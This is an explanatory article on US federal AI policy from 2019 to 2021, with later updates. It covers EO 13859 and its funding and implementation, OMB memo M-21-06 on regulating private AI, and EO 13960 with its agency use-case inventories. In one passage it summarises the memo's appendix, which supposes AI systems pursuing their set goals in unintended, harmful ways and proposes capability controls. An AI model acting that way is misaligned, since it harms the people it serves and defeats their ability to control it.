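# US federal AI policy in Trump's first term: the American AI Initiative, the 2020 rules and the National AI Initiative Act

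## Executive Order 13859 and the American AI Initiative (2019)

Between February 2019 and January 2021, the United States adopted its first set of government-wide policies on artificial intelligence (AI). The first was Executive Order 13859, which President Donald Trump signed on February 11, 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy under which agencies were to favor AI in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to outside researchers, and prepare guidance on regulation and technical standards. In November 2020, the White House budget office issued a memo on regulating private-sector AI. Trump signed another executive order in December, on the government's own use of AI, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021.

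An executive order (EO) is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and agencies must follow it as far as existing law allows. It cannot override a statute or provide money, since only Congress can appropriate funds, and a later president can revoke it. Most modern orders, including EO 13859, end by stating that they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

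### The institutions and the people

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agency budgets, management and rulemaking, which gives it leverage over other departments. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy, but it has far less power to compel others to act. In May 2018, the White House created the Select Committee on AI, a group of senior agency officials, to coordinate federal AI work. EO 13859 put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating the initiative, and the committee's co-chairs decided which agencies were "implementing agencies" that had to pursue the order's objectives.

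Michael Kratsios led the work at OSTP, first as deputy US chief technology officer and, from August 2019, as chief technology officer. Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, ran AI policy there and became Kratsios's deputy. Kratsios returned to OSTP as its director in 2025, during Trump's second term.

Concern about China had been growing before the order. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and several other governments published AI strategies over the next year and a half. The Obama administration had issued a federal AI research plan in 2016, but no president had yet given agencies a formal order on AI. EO 13859 refers to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" without naming China. Trump signed a separate national security memorandum on protecting the American advantage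 in AI the same day.

### What the order required

Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), opens with five principles. The United States was to drive technical breakthroughs, develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and deploying AI, train workers, foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy, and promote an international environment that opened markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from rivals. The order's six objectives mostly restate these principles as tasks, covering investment in research, access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to the use of AI, standards, training, and an action plan against foreign competitors.

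The order required agencies that fund or perform research and development (R&D) to treat AI as a priority and budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but it set no figure or minimum. The reporting duties were much more specific. Each year agencies had to send their plans to OMB and OSTP through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates federal computing research. Then, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they had to identify the programs that the AI priority would affect and estimate the spending on each. An agency could therefore comply fully without increasing its AI spending, as long as it met these reporting duties.

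The order required all agencies to review their data and models for ways to give outside researchers more access, while protecting privacy and security. Six agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Science Foundation, also had to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers where appropriate. Agencies that award educational grants were to consider AI a priority within existing fellowship and service programs, with a preference for American citizens. OMB was to write a memo on how agencies should regulate AI, and regulators would then send OMB their plans for following it.

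The action plan on foreign competitors was the least visible part of the order. The national security adviser had to organize and deliver it within 120 days, and the government could classify all or part of it.

Several deadlines ran from the date of signature. The 180-day ones fell on August 10, 2019.

| Due | Task | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 | OMB notice asking the public which federal data and models to open or improve | Published July 10, 2019 |
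| June 11, 2019 | Action plan to protect the US advantage in AI | Delivered to the president, if at all, under terms that allowed secrecy |
| August 10, 2019 | Plan for federal work on AI standards | Issued August 9, 2019 |
| August 10, 2019 | OMB memo on regulating AI | Draft in January 2020, final version in November 2020 |
| August 10, 2019 | Select Committee report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | Published November 2020 |

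The memo was 15 months late. Its deadline was hard to meet because the order also required OMB to release a draft for public comment first.

### The standards plan

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, submitted the standards plan a day early. Such standards are documents that set out shared terms, test methods or requirements. In the United States, private bodies write most of them as voluntary consensus standards, which industry and other parties agree on and nobody is legally bound to follow.

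NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) followed that model. Federal agencies would contribute technical expertise, explain their own needs, and cite the finished standards in purchasing and regulation. NIST contrasted this with governments that manage standards centrally and use them as industrial policy, sometimes at the expense of open markets. It also warned that a standard written too early may rest on poor technical understanding, while one written too late may fail because established companies have already built around something else.

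The plan identified nine areas for standards work, including terminology, data, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. NIST acknowledged that standards bodies were only beginning to consider trustworthiness. People broadly agreed that AI standards should address ethical and social issues, but NIST thought it unclear how to include them or whether the science was ready. It therefore made four modest recommendations: better coordination and expertise among agencies (including a designated standards coordinator), research on how to measure trustworthiness, more partnerships with industry, and more engagement abroad. It also sorted agency involvement in standards efforts into four levels: monitoring, participating, influencing and leading.

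A congressional committee directed the Commerce Department to report on the steps it had taken in response to the recommendations and to develop a career path for federal standards experts. NIST prepared the report.

### Three definitions of AI

Section 9 of EO 13859 defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" and then lists kinds of investment, such as research on core techniques, prototype systems, data sets and standards. This is circular, since a reader must already know what AI is to tell which investments belong. The definition is perhaps tolerable for budget accounting, but it does not work for regulators, because a product that a private company builds with private money is not a federal investment. For its plan, NIST had to write its own working definition, which covers software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions,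 or do tasks that call for human-like sensing, thinking or action.

A better-formed definition was already on the books. Section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which Trump had signed in August 2018, gives five alternatives, and a system qualifies if it meets any one of them:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data;
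- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

OMB used this definition in its memo on regulation, and Trump used it in the second executive order. It is broad enough that some fairly ordinary automation could satisfy the first alternative, and much of its scope depends on what "human-like" means.

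The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defined AI in a third way, close to the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted in 2019. Under the Act, AI is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. Such a system perceives its environment, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to produce options for information or action. This definition describes inputs and outputs and no longer compares AI with humans. It is somewhat dated because it omits "content", which the OECD added to its own list of outputs in 2023, after systems that generate text and images had become widespread. Still, it has lasted best in federal law. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy, EO 14179, adopted it, according to the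 notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

An agency following the research provisions of EO 13859, the 2020 memo and the Act would be working with three different definitions of the same word.

### The money

EO 13859 provided no new funding, and its closing provisions made its implementation subject to the availability of appropriations. The lack of new money was the most common complaint at the time. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, welcomed the order but argued that redirecting existing funds would not be enough and that the administration should ask Congress for substantially more. No president can appropriate money by executive order, which partly answers the complaint. But a president can ask Congress for money, and in February 2019 the administration had set no funding target for its stated priority.

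In February 2020, a year after the order, Trump committed to doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research over two years, according to an archived White House page on the strategy. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, gave the end point as fiscal 2022, which began in October 2021. The natural baseline is the $973.5 million that AIhub's *USA releases American AI Initiative annual report* (2020) gave for fiscal 2020, which would put the goal at about $1.95 billion.

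Checking the pledge is complicated because NITRD has published figures for budget requests to Congress, enacted budgets and actual spending, which measure different things.

| Fiscal year | Federal AI R&D, $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 | Request |
| 2020 | about 1,118 | Enacted (calculated from the 2021 request) |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 | Request |
| 2022 | about 1,700 | Request (calculated from the 2023 request) |
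| 2023 | about 1,800 | Request |
| 2023 | 3,121.9 | Actual |
| 2024 | 2,977.5 | Enacted |
| 2025 | 3,316.1 | Request |

The fiscal 2021 request was a serious move towards the goal. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* reports that it was 54.3% above the previous year's request and 34.4% above what Congress had enacted. About $912 million was for work mainly on AI, and the rest was for AI-related work that agencies filed under other headings, such as robotics.

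Stanford University's annual AI Index compiled spending figures from NITRD's reports. It lists about $0.56 billion in fiscal 2018, $1.1 billion in 2019, $1.4 billion in 2020, $1.75 billion in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2022. The 2022 figure is nearly 80% above the $973.5 million request, but only about a fifth above the amount later reported for 2020. Spending did not double by the deadline on either measure, although Trump had left office by then and the Biden administration wrote the 2022 request.

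The series shows spending tripling between 2018 and 2022. Some of that increase is probably due to better counting, since agencies were learning to use a new budget category. The fiscal 2020 total, for example, grew from $973.5 million in the request to about $1.4 billion in later reporting. NITRD also cautioned that its figures were comparable only with other NITRD figures.

Fiscal 2023 is the most recent year for which NITRD gives actual spending. The total, $3.1 billion, is more than three times the 2020 request, but the request for 2023 was only $1.8 billion. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) noted that the 2023 figures newly included reporting from the Defense Department, and NITRD's "nondefense" total now lists the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency among its contributors. Federal AI research has clearly grown since 2019, but these totals don't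 show how much of the growth is new research and how much is wider reporting.

The order did give the government a standard way to add up its civilian AI research spending, which it had lacked before. NITRD attributes the annual figures directly to EO 13859.

### The administration's own account

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its one-year report, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, on February 26, 2020. Kratsios and Parker wrote in a joint letter, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, that the administration had made "critical progress". *Trump Administration Releases American Artificial Intelligence Initiative's One Year Annual Report* (2020), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, summarized the claimed progress as limits on new regulation, more funding and better tracking of research, wider access to federal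 data and computing, and international collaboration.

OSTP's announcement, which the Federal Laboratory Consortium reprinted as *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020), emphasized that the administration had proposed the first AI regulatory framework, issued the first strategy for federal work on AI standards and published the first agency-by-agency account of AI research spending. The strategy and the spending account were solid, finished work, but the regulatory framework was still a draft. The announcement also said the administration had "called for" record investment, which is accurate but refers to a funding request.

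The announcement also credited the administration with leading the development of the first international AI principles. The United States and 41 other governments adopted these OECD principles in May 2019. They are not legally binding, and they call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. Adopting them was a notable commitment for an administration often skeptical of international bodies, and it fitted the order's aim of shaping rules abroad before others did.

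### What outside researchers could verify

The fullest independent check of whether agencies had carried out EO 13859 came nearly two years after Trump left office. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) on December 20, 2022. They divided EO 13859, Executive Order 13960 on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. They searched for public evidence that the responsible agency had met each requirement as of November 23, 2022, and coded each one as implemented, not implemented or unknown.

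They coded 27% of the 45 requirements as implemented, 16% as not implemented and 58% as unknown (the shares add to 101% because of rounding). The study's text gives the number implemented as 11, but its tables add up to 12, which matches the 27%. EO 13859 did better than the other two measures, with 9 of its 23 requirements (39%) implemented. If the tables are right, the other two had only 3 of their combined 22 requirements implemented.

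Lawrence, Cui and Ho called the findings "sobering" and saw in them a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity in agencies. The figures support this only in part. "Unknown" means that the researchers found no public proof, so an agency that did the work but never published it scores the same as one that did nothing. This matters for EO 13859 because much of the work it required was internal, such as budget plans sent to OMB, advice to other committees and an action plan that could be secret. Only 16% of the requirements were confirmed failures. The method also gives every requirement equal weight, so publishing a notice in the Federal Register counts as much as writing the government's policy on regulating AI.

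Even so, the large unknown share means that Congress and the public could not tell whether agencies had carried out most of a national strategy more than three years after it began. Later practice suggests that this was at least partly avoidable. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes a similar exercise on President Biden's 2023 AI order, EO 14110. Of the 69 requirements due within 180 days that the White House claimed to have completed, researchers could confirm 49, or 71%. That rate covers only requirements the White House had already marked as done, so the comparison favors the Biden order, but the researchers did find that public reporting had improved.

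### Where the order stands

EO 13859 is still in force. No later president has revoked it, and Stanford HAI's list marks EO 14110 as rescinded but not EO 13859. In July 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) cited it as the first executive order on AI. Most of its deadlines were for one-time tasks and have passed. The annual spending reports continue, and the 2020 Act now also requires them.

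On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a new order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). NITRD's website now lists the federal working group on AI research, which dates from 2018, as the Super Intelligence R&D group. Other agencies had not made the change by early December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The new name does not alter the definition in the 2020 Act, which only Congress can amend.

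## OMB memo M-21-06 on regulating private-sector AI (2020)

OMB memorandum M-21-06 is the guidance on AI regulation that EO 13859 had ordered. It sets out how federal agencies should decide whether to regulate the AI that companies build and sell, and how to do so. It places no duties on the companies. Agencies have reason to follow it because the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews significant draft regulations before agencies can issue them. OIRA would probably question an AI rule written without regard to the memo.

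### From draft to final text

Russell Vought, then OMB's acting director, released a draft of the memo on January 7, 2020. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register on January 13, with comments due by March 13. In the Associated Press report *White House proposes guidelines for regulating the use of AI*, O'Brien expected the vagueness of the principles to disappoint watchdogs worried about AI in mortgage lending and hiring. *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, credited the draft with calling for public engagement, non-discrimination and transparency as well as innovation.

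OMB issued the final memo on November 17, 2020, 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) kept the draft's ten principles and most of its wording, but some of its changes work against others.

Some of the changes from Vought's draft made the memo friendlier to regulation. The draft had warned agencies against a "precautionary approach". The final version keeps that warning but first says that narrow, evidence-based rules aimed at identifiable risks could help American companies compete. It also acknowledges that agencies may need rules to protect privacy, and that a rule which reduces accidents can help an industry by building public trust. Other changes made the memo less friendly to regulation. The final version added a presumption that regulators should permit an AI application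 that lowers risk overall, cautioned against mandates that would harm innovation, and strengthened the preference for voluntary consensus standards by changing "should" to "must".

The draft asked agencies only to send OMB their plans for following the memo. The final version also required them to post the plans on their websites, which mattered later.

### Scope

The memo covers AI that people outside the federal government develop and deploy. It applies to every executive department and agency, including independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OMB had little power over the independent regulators in 2020 because OIRA did not review their rules. Trump extended that review to them in February 2025 with EO 14215, so OMB now has more formal power to hold them to the memo than it did when Vought signed it.

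It also "focuses on" narrow AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialized tasks from data. The draft expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which it described as AI that might be conscious, match or outperform humans across many kinds of task, or improve its own general abilities. The final version dropped that sentence without replacing it. The memo therefore doesn't bar an agency from applying it to a general-purpose chatbot today, but it offers little guidance on doing so.

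### What an agency must do before it regulates

Vought's starting point is that agencies should consider a new rule only once they have decided that federal regulation is necessary. The main text and a technical appendix together describe how an agency gets there:

1. **Identify a need.** The agency explains what problem it wants to solve, such as a market failure, legal uncertainty, discrimination or a threat to privacy.
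2. **Check what already exists.** Federal, state or local rules may cover the problem, or private parties may be able to deal with it.
3. **Compare the AI with what it replaces.** The agency asks whether the AI makes different kinds of error from the old system and how much risk people already tolerate there.
4. **Weigh costs and benefits.** The agency estimates both for each option, in physical units (accidents avoided, for example) and in money where it can. It describes the rest in words, including effects on fairness, dignity and civil liberties.
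5. **Match the response to the risk.** Disclosure or consumer education may be enough for low-risk uses. For high-risk uses the agency looks at who could get hurt, whether there is a backup, and how anyone would detect and fix a failure.
6. **Consider alternatives to regulation.** An agency can issue guidance for a sector, run pilot programs, waive existing rules, rely on voluntary consensus standards or promote voluntary frameworks.

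Most of this predated the memo. President Clinton's EO 12866 of 1993, which the memo cites repeatedly, already required agencies to weigh costs and benefits and choose the approach with the largest net benefit. The third step is the most specific to AI. It stops regulators from requiring software to be perfect when people doing the same job are not.

A precautionary regulator restricts a technology until someone shows that it is safe. Vought told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that sets an "impossibly high standard" and so keeps the benefits of AI from society. Under the memo, agencies need not "mitigate every foreseeable risk".

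The memo places a somewhat heavier burden of proof on agencies than on companies. An agency has to show a clear public need before it regulates, but the section on benefits and costs presumes that companies would not invest heavily in AI unless it had significant economic potential. Companies invest when they expect a profit, and a profitable product can still leave other people worse off. The memo partly corrects for this by telling agencies to count full societal costs.

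In the memo's appendix, Vought warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the system may pursue the goals they set in ways that differ from what they wanted, and cause harm nobody intended. AI researchers call this the alignment problem. He suggested that agencies consider "capability control methods" for high-risk uses, which limit what a system can do when it fails. He proposed no separate procedure for these risks because he considered existing approaches to risk still relevant, though they might need adjustment.

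### The ten principles

Six of the ten principles concern how agencies behave. Under the three about process, agencies should let the public take part in rulemaking, use sound scientific evidence, and coordinate with other agencies. The other three are about judgment and say that agencies should assess risks consistently, weigh benefits against costs, and stay flexible by regulating performance instead of prescribing technical designs.

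The remaining four principles describe what the AI should be like. Agencies should promote AI that deserves public trust, consider whether it discriminates (and whether it discriminates less than the people it replaces), consider when users need to know that AI is in use, and encourage safety and security from design through operation. Agencies need only "take into consideration" all ten principles, as far as the law allows, and none sets a minimum standard that a product must meet.

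### An invented example

Suppose software can read medical scans for cancer (all numbers here are made up). Doctors read 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show cancer, and they miss 100 of those cases. The software would miss only 60, but 40 of those would come from older scanners, which produce a tenth of the images. The developer barely used images from these scanners in training. Doctors miss only 10 cases on them. A doctor's reading costs $30 per scan, the software costs nothing to run, and both give false alarms equally often.

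| Option | Missed, newer scanners | Missed, older scanners | Total missed | Cost of doctors' readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the software | 90 | 10 | 100 | $3,000,000 |
| Allow it without conditions | 20 | 40 | 60 | $0 |
| Publish a warning about older scanners, which half of hospitals follow | 20 | 25 | 45 | $150,000 |
| Require doctors to read images from older scanners | 20 | 10 | 30 | $300,000 |

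Under the memo's test, the agency would not bar the software, because a ban would cost more and miss more cancers than any other option. The agency would also find the problem with the older scanners, because the test requires it to ask whether the AI changes the type of errors. Since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, the agency might need only a condition on approval rather than a new rule.

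After that, the agency has a lot of discretion. Requiring a doctor for the older scanners prevents 15 more missed cancers than the warning does, at $10,000 each, which looks cheap. But the memo favors non-regulatory options where they work, and the requirement adds almost nothing if nearly every hospital would follow the warning, so the agency has to guess how many would. It must also decide how much it matters that patients on older scanners, perhaps mostly in poorer areas, would face four times as many misses under the second option while patients overall do better. The memo tells agencies to consider such distributional effects but doesn't specify how much weight they should get. It would allow an official to leave the software alone, citing the presumption in favor of AI that lowers risk, or to impose the requirement, citing the principles on fairness and safety.

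### The Brookings criticism

The most detailed criticism of the memo was Alex Engler's *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, which Brookings published on December 8, 2020, three weeks after the final text. Engler approved of the memo's separation of private from government AI, its sector-by-sector approach, its attention to risk, and its use of technical standards. He objected to its balance, because it has whole sections on alternatives to regulation and on reducing barriers to AI but no comparable account of the harm AI can do.

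Engler agreed with the memo that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues", but argued that plenty of others can systematize discrimination, shift power away from consumers and front-line workers, and let companies conduct large-scale surveillance. They can also make decisions harder to understand and so harder to challenge in court. Several agencies already had AI issues to address, including the FDA on medical devices that change with new data and the Transportation Department on autonomous vehicles.

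Engler also argued that the ten principles are a checklist agencies must complete before they can regulate, and that this suggested an intent to head off new rules. The memo's text only partly supports this. The sentence Engler quoted makes regulation depend on "the foregoing section", which covers innovation and growth. The principles come after that section and also apply to non-regulatory measures. Agencies do have to meet a condition before regulating, but it comes from the innovation section, which if anything strengthens the broader complaint about priorities.

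Under EO 12866, OIRA reviews significant rules, including those that have a large economic impact or raise novel legal or policy issues. Many AI rules would raise such issues. OIRA's small staff might lack the expertise to review them well, and Engler thought that OIRA's reading of the memo could create new burdens for agencies.

The memo's text offers a partial defense. It acknowledges risks to privacy, civil liberties, health and safety, and says that agencies must carefully assess and appropriately address them. It also mentions AI that violates anti-discrimination law, and nothing in it stops an agency from enforcing existing statutes. Kratsios had made the political case in a Bloomberg opinion piece in January 2020, arguing that the best answer to authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its allies to remain the leading centers of innovation. That argument explains why the administration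 put innovation first, but it does little to answer Engler, whose examples were mostly about American companies' effects on people in the United States.

Engler soon softened his criticism slightly. In Brookings' *How the Biden administration should tackle AI oversight*, he still described the memo as seemingly meant to deter new safeguards and urged President Biden to amend it, but he conceded that this might be "an overly critical reading" and that the memo did make agencies think about regulating AI. The dispute was largely over emphasis, which matters because the memo leaves so much to the judgment of the people applying it.

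### The agency plans

Engler thought the memo's most valuable contribution might be the plans it required from agencies. Each plan had to list the statutes that let the agency regulate AI, the information it collected from companies about AI, the high-priority uses of AI within its authority, existing regulatory barriers, and any rules it was planning. The plans were due on May 17, 2021, four months into Biden's term. *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, from the law firm Wiley, had pointed out that the timing meant new leadership would prepare them.

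Most agencies did not post a plan. A 2022 study by Lawrence, Cui and Ho of how agencies had carried out federal AI policy found plans from only 5 of 41 agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department first posted a notice that it had "no information in response" (Department of Energy, *M-21-06*, 2021). It then completed the form, entering "None" under all five headings (Department of Energy, 2021).

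Agencies that answered "None" may have been reading OMB's template literally rather than evading the question. EO 13859 had told agencies to review their authorities "relevant to" AI, but the template asked for statutes that authorize regulations "specifically" on AI, and very few laws mentioned AI at all in 2021. HHS had a good deal to report because it considered how its general powers apply to AI. OMB would probably have received more useful plans if the template had kept the order's wording.

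It was also unclear which agencies had to submit plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OSTP had never told them. GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies a list of those covered, and OSTP disagreed. The figure of 41 is therefore hard to check, and some agencies that submitted no plan may not have thought they owed one.

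Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, found that HHS still appeared to be the only agency to have answered the memo in detail. Their report, from the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, two left-leaning policy groups, urged the other agencies to respond despite the delay. Although the memo was meant to restrain regulation, the report used it as a starting point for proposing more. Taking the HHS plan as inspiration, it reviewed the powers of the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and made more than 80 recommendations.

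The Agriculture, Homeland Security and Interior departments told GAO that they would finish their plans by December 2024, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all three among 16 agencies that had yet to carry out GAO's recommendations. It reports that the Transportation Department had submitted its plan to OMB by July 2025.

### State laws and EO 14365

A short passage of the memo states that agencies "may use their authority" against inconsistent, burdensome or duplicative state laws that prevent a national market from emerging. Where a uniform national standard is not essential, agencies should consider not regulating. The passage gives agencies no new power, because they can override state law only under authority that Congress has granted them. Many agencies have little or no such authority that covers AI.

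The passage is also in tension with the rest of the memo, which discourages new federal rules, because an agency usually has to issue a federal rule to displace a state's. If agencies don't regulate, states are free to do so, and by 2025 many had.

Trump took a much more direct approach in EO 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of conflicting state laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and Kratsios and the White House AI adviser to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

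M-21-06 and EO 14365 both aim for a single national market with light rules, but neither an OMB memo nor an executive order can repeal a state law. M-21-06 leaves it to each agency to deal with state laws if the issue comes up while it is considering a rule. EO 14365 targets state laws directly, without waiting for an agency to regulate. It also requests legislation, acknowledging that existing powers might not be enough.

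### Current status

M-21-06 appears to still be in force. On his first day in office, Biden revoked two deregulatory orders that the memo cites, but he left the memo alone. Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy called for changes only to two later memos, both on the government's own AI. The best evidence is a 2025 GAO review of guidance with current requirements for agencies, which included M-21-06. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI and security deals with highly capable general systems, which are outside the memo's scope of narrow AI.

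## Executive Order 13960 on the government's own use of AI (2020)

On December 3, 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960 to govern agencies' own use of AI, which OMB's memo M-21-06, issued 16 days earlier, does not cover. The order sets principles for civilian agencies that build, buy or use AI. It also requires each agency to publish a yearly AI use case inventory, which lists its non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI. A use case is one application of AI to a particular job, such as analyzing drone photographs.

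The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020) presented the order as a way to improve services while fostering public trust. It justified safeguards on the practical ground that agencies would find it hard to adopt AI that the public didn't trust.

### The nine principles

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) lists nine principles that agencies "shall adhere to" when they design, develop, acquire or use AI.

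| Principle | What an agency must do |
|---|---|
| Lawful and respectful of national values | Follow the Constitution and other law, including on privacy and civil rights |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | Seek uses whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and whose risks it can assess and manage |
| Accurate, reliable and effective | Keep each use consistent with what the AI was trained for |
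| Safe, secure and resilient | Protect the AI against weaknesses, manipulation and attack |
| Understandable | Make sure that experts, users and others can understand the AI's operations and results well enough |
| Responsible and traceable | Give people clear roles, and document the AI's design, inputs and outputs where practicable |
| Regularly monitored | Test the AI against these principles, and keep a way to override it or switch it off if it misbehaves |
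| Transparent | Tell Congress and the public about its AI, subject to limits for privacy, law enforcement and security |
| Accountable | Enforce and audit safeguards, and train the staff responsible |

The second principle is stricter than anything M-21-06 applies to private companies. It requires an agency to expect large net benefits from its own AI, whereas the memo requires a regulator to justify stepping in. This seems reasonable, since people can't switch to a different tax authority or border service.

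The order sets no criteria for meeting its principles. AI must be "sufficiently understandable", for example, but agencies decide what that means. The wording on switching AI off is also weaker than the rest. Agencies "shall ensure" regular testing, but the means of deactivating AI only "should be maintained". Like EO 13859, the order gives nobody a right to sue over a violation. Trump left the details to OMB, which had 180 days to post a roadmap of the guidance it would write.

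### Who and what is exempt

The order exempts the Defense Department and any agency or part of an agency that works wholly within the intelligence community. The Defense Department and the intelligence community had each adopted their own AI ethics principles earlier in 2020. The order also exempts independent regulators, but only by citing a paragraph of the US Code, so this exemption is easy to miss.

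At the agencies it does cover, the order exempts three kinds of AI:

- AI in defense or national security systems;
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation;
- AI research and development, although the principles should inform research aimed at future government use.

Agencies can determine for themselves that something is a national security system, and they decide which uses are too sensitive to publish. John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that "the public can't easily test those withholdings" the way it can under the Freedom of Information Act.

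In March 2026, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses as of June 2025, and that 65 of them were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. The agency may have had good reasons for omitting each one, but its public list could show less than half of its AI uses.

### How the inventories were meant to work

The order set out a sequence of steps:

1. **Guidance.** The Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, publishes the criteria and format for inventories within 60 days.
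2. **Inventory.** Each agency lists its current and planned uses within 180 days of that guidance, and every year afterwards. It also checks whether the AI it already operates is consistent with the order.
3. **Sharing.** The agency shares its inventory with other agencies within 60 days of completing it.
4. **Fix or retire.** Within 120 days of completing the inventory, a responsible official approves plans to bring each non-compliant application into line or retire it. The agency then tries to carry out those plans within another 180 days, as far as its resources allow.
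5. **Publication.** The agency publishes the inventory, also within 120 days of completing it.

Most of these deadlines ran from the completion of an earlier step, so if the guidance was late, everything after it could be late without any agency breaking the order.

Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases* dates the first published inventories to June 2022, about seven months later than originally scheduled. EPIC's *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency* described only partial compliance that summer. GAO's December 2023 audit and later updates found that other duties took even longer.

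| Task | Due if every step was on time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on inventories | February 1, 2021 | The council's guidance carries the date 2021 |
| OMB roadmap | June 1, 2021 | Still missing in 2023; GAO accepted President Biden's October 2023 AI order in its place |
| Agencies complete inventories | July 31, 2021 | Timing varied, and many agencies had published nothing by late 2022 |
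| Agencies publish inventories | November 28, 2021 | The first appeared in June 2022 |
| Officials approve fix-or-retire plans | November 28, 2021 | GAO was still asking at least six agencies for them in December 2023 |

The six included the departments of Commerce, Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and the Interior. This failure was more serious than a late list because only the fix-or-retire plan required an agency to do something about bad AI.

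### What the first inventories left out

In a 2022 Stanford study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for inventories from 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found none for 168 (76%).

That figure probably overstates the failure. The order applies only to agencies that have AI uses within its scope, and an agency without any does not have to say so. A missing inventory could therefore mean that an agency had nothing to report or that it had ignored the order. The researchers also looked at 23 large agencies known to use AI and found that 11 had no inventory. This is stronger evidence of noncompliance, because a lack of AI could not explain those missing inventories.

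It was also unclear whose inventory to look for, because a department might publish one list for all its bureaus. A bureau with no list of its own may have reported through its parent department. The order's definition of AI is so broad that officials could reasonably disagree about what belonged on the list. GAO later found two inventories containing entries that the agencies then decided were not AI.

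Even a published inventory could omit something important. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the face recognition system that its Customs and Border Protection agency uses to identify travelers. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, since passengers can see the cameras at airports. The department would still count as compliant in a tally of agencies with inventories.

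GAO's audit of the lists found that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal 2022, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five of the 20 agencies had provided comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was in use or still planned.

### The AI in Government Act

Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 in the same month that Trump signed the order, as part of a large spending bill that became law in late December. The act required OMB to issue a memo by October 2021 on how agencies should buy and use AI, remove barriers to its use, and address discriminatory effects. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the memo or state in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Such statements would have resolved much of the confusion over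 missing inventories.

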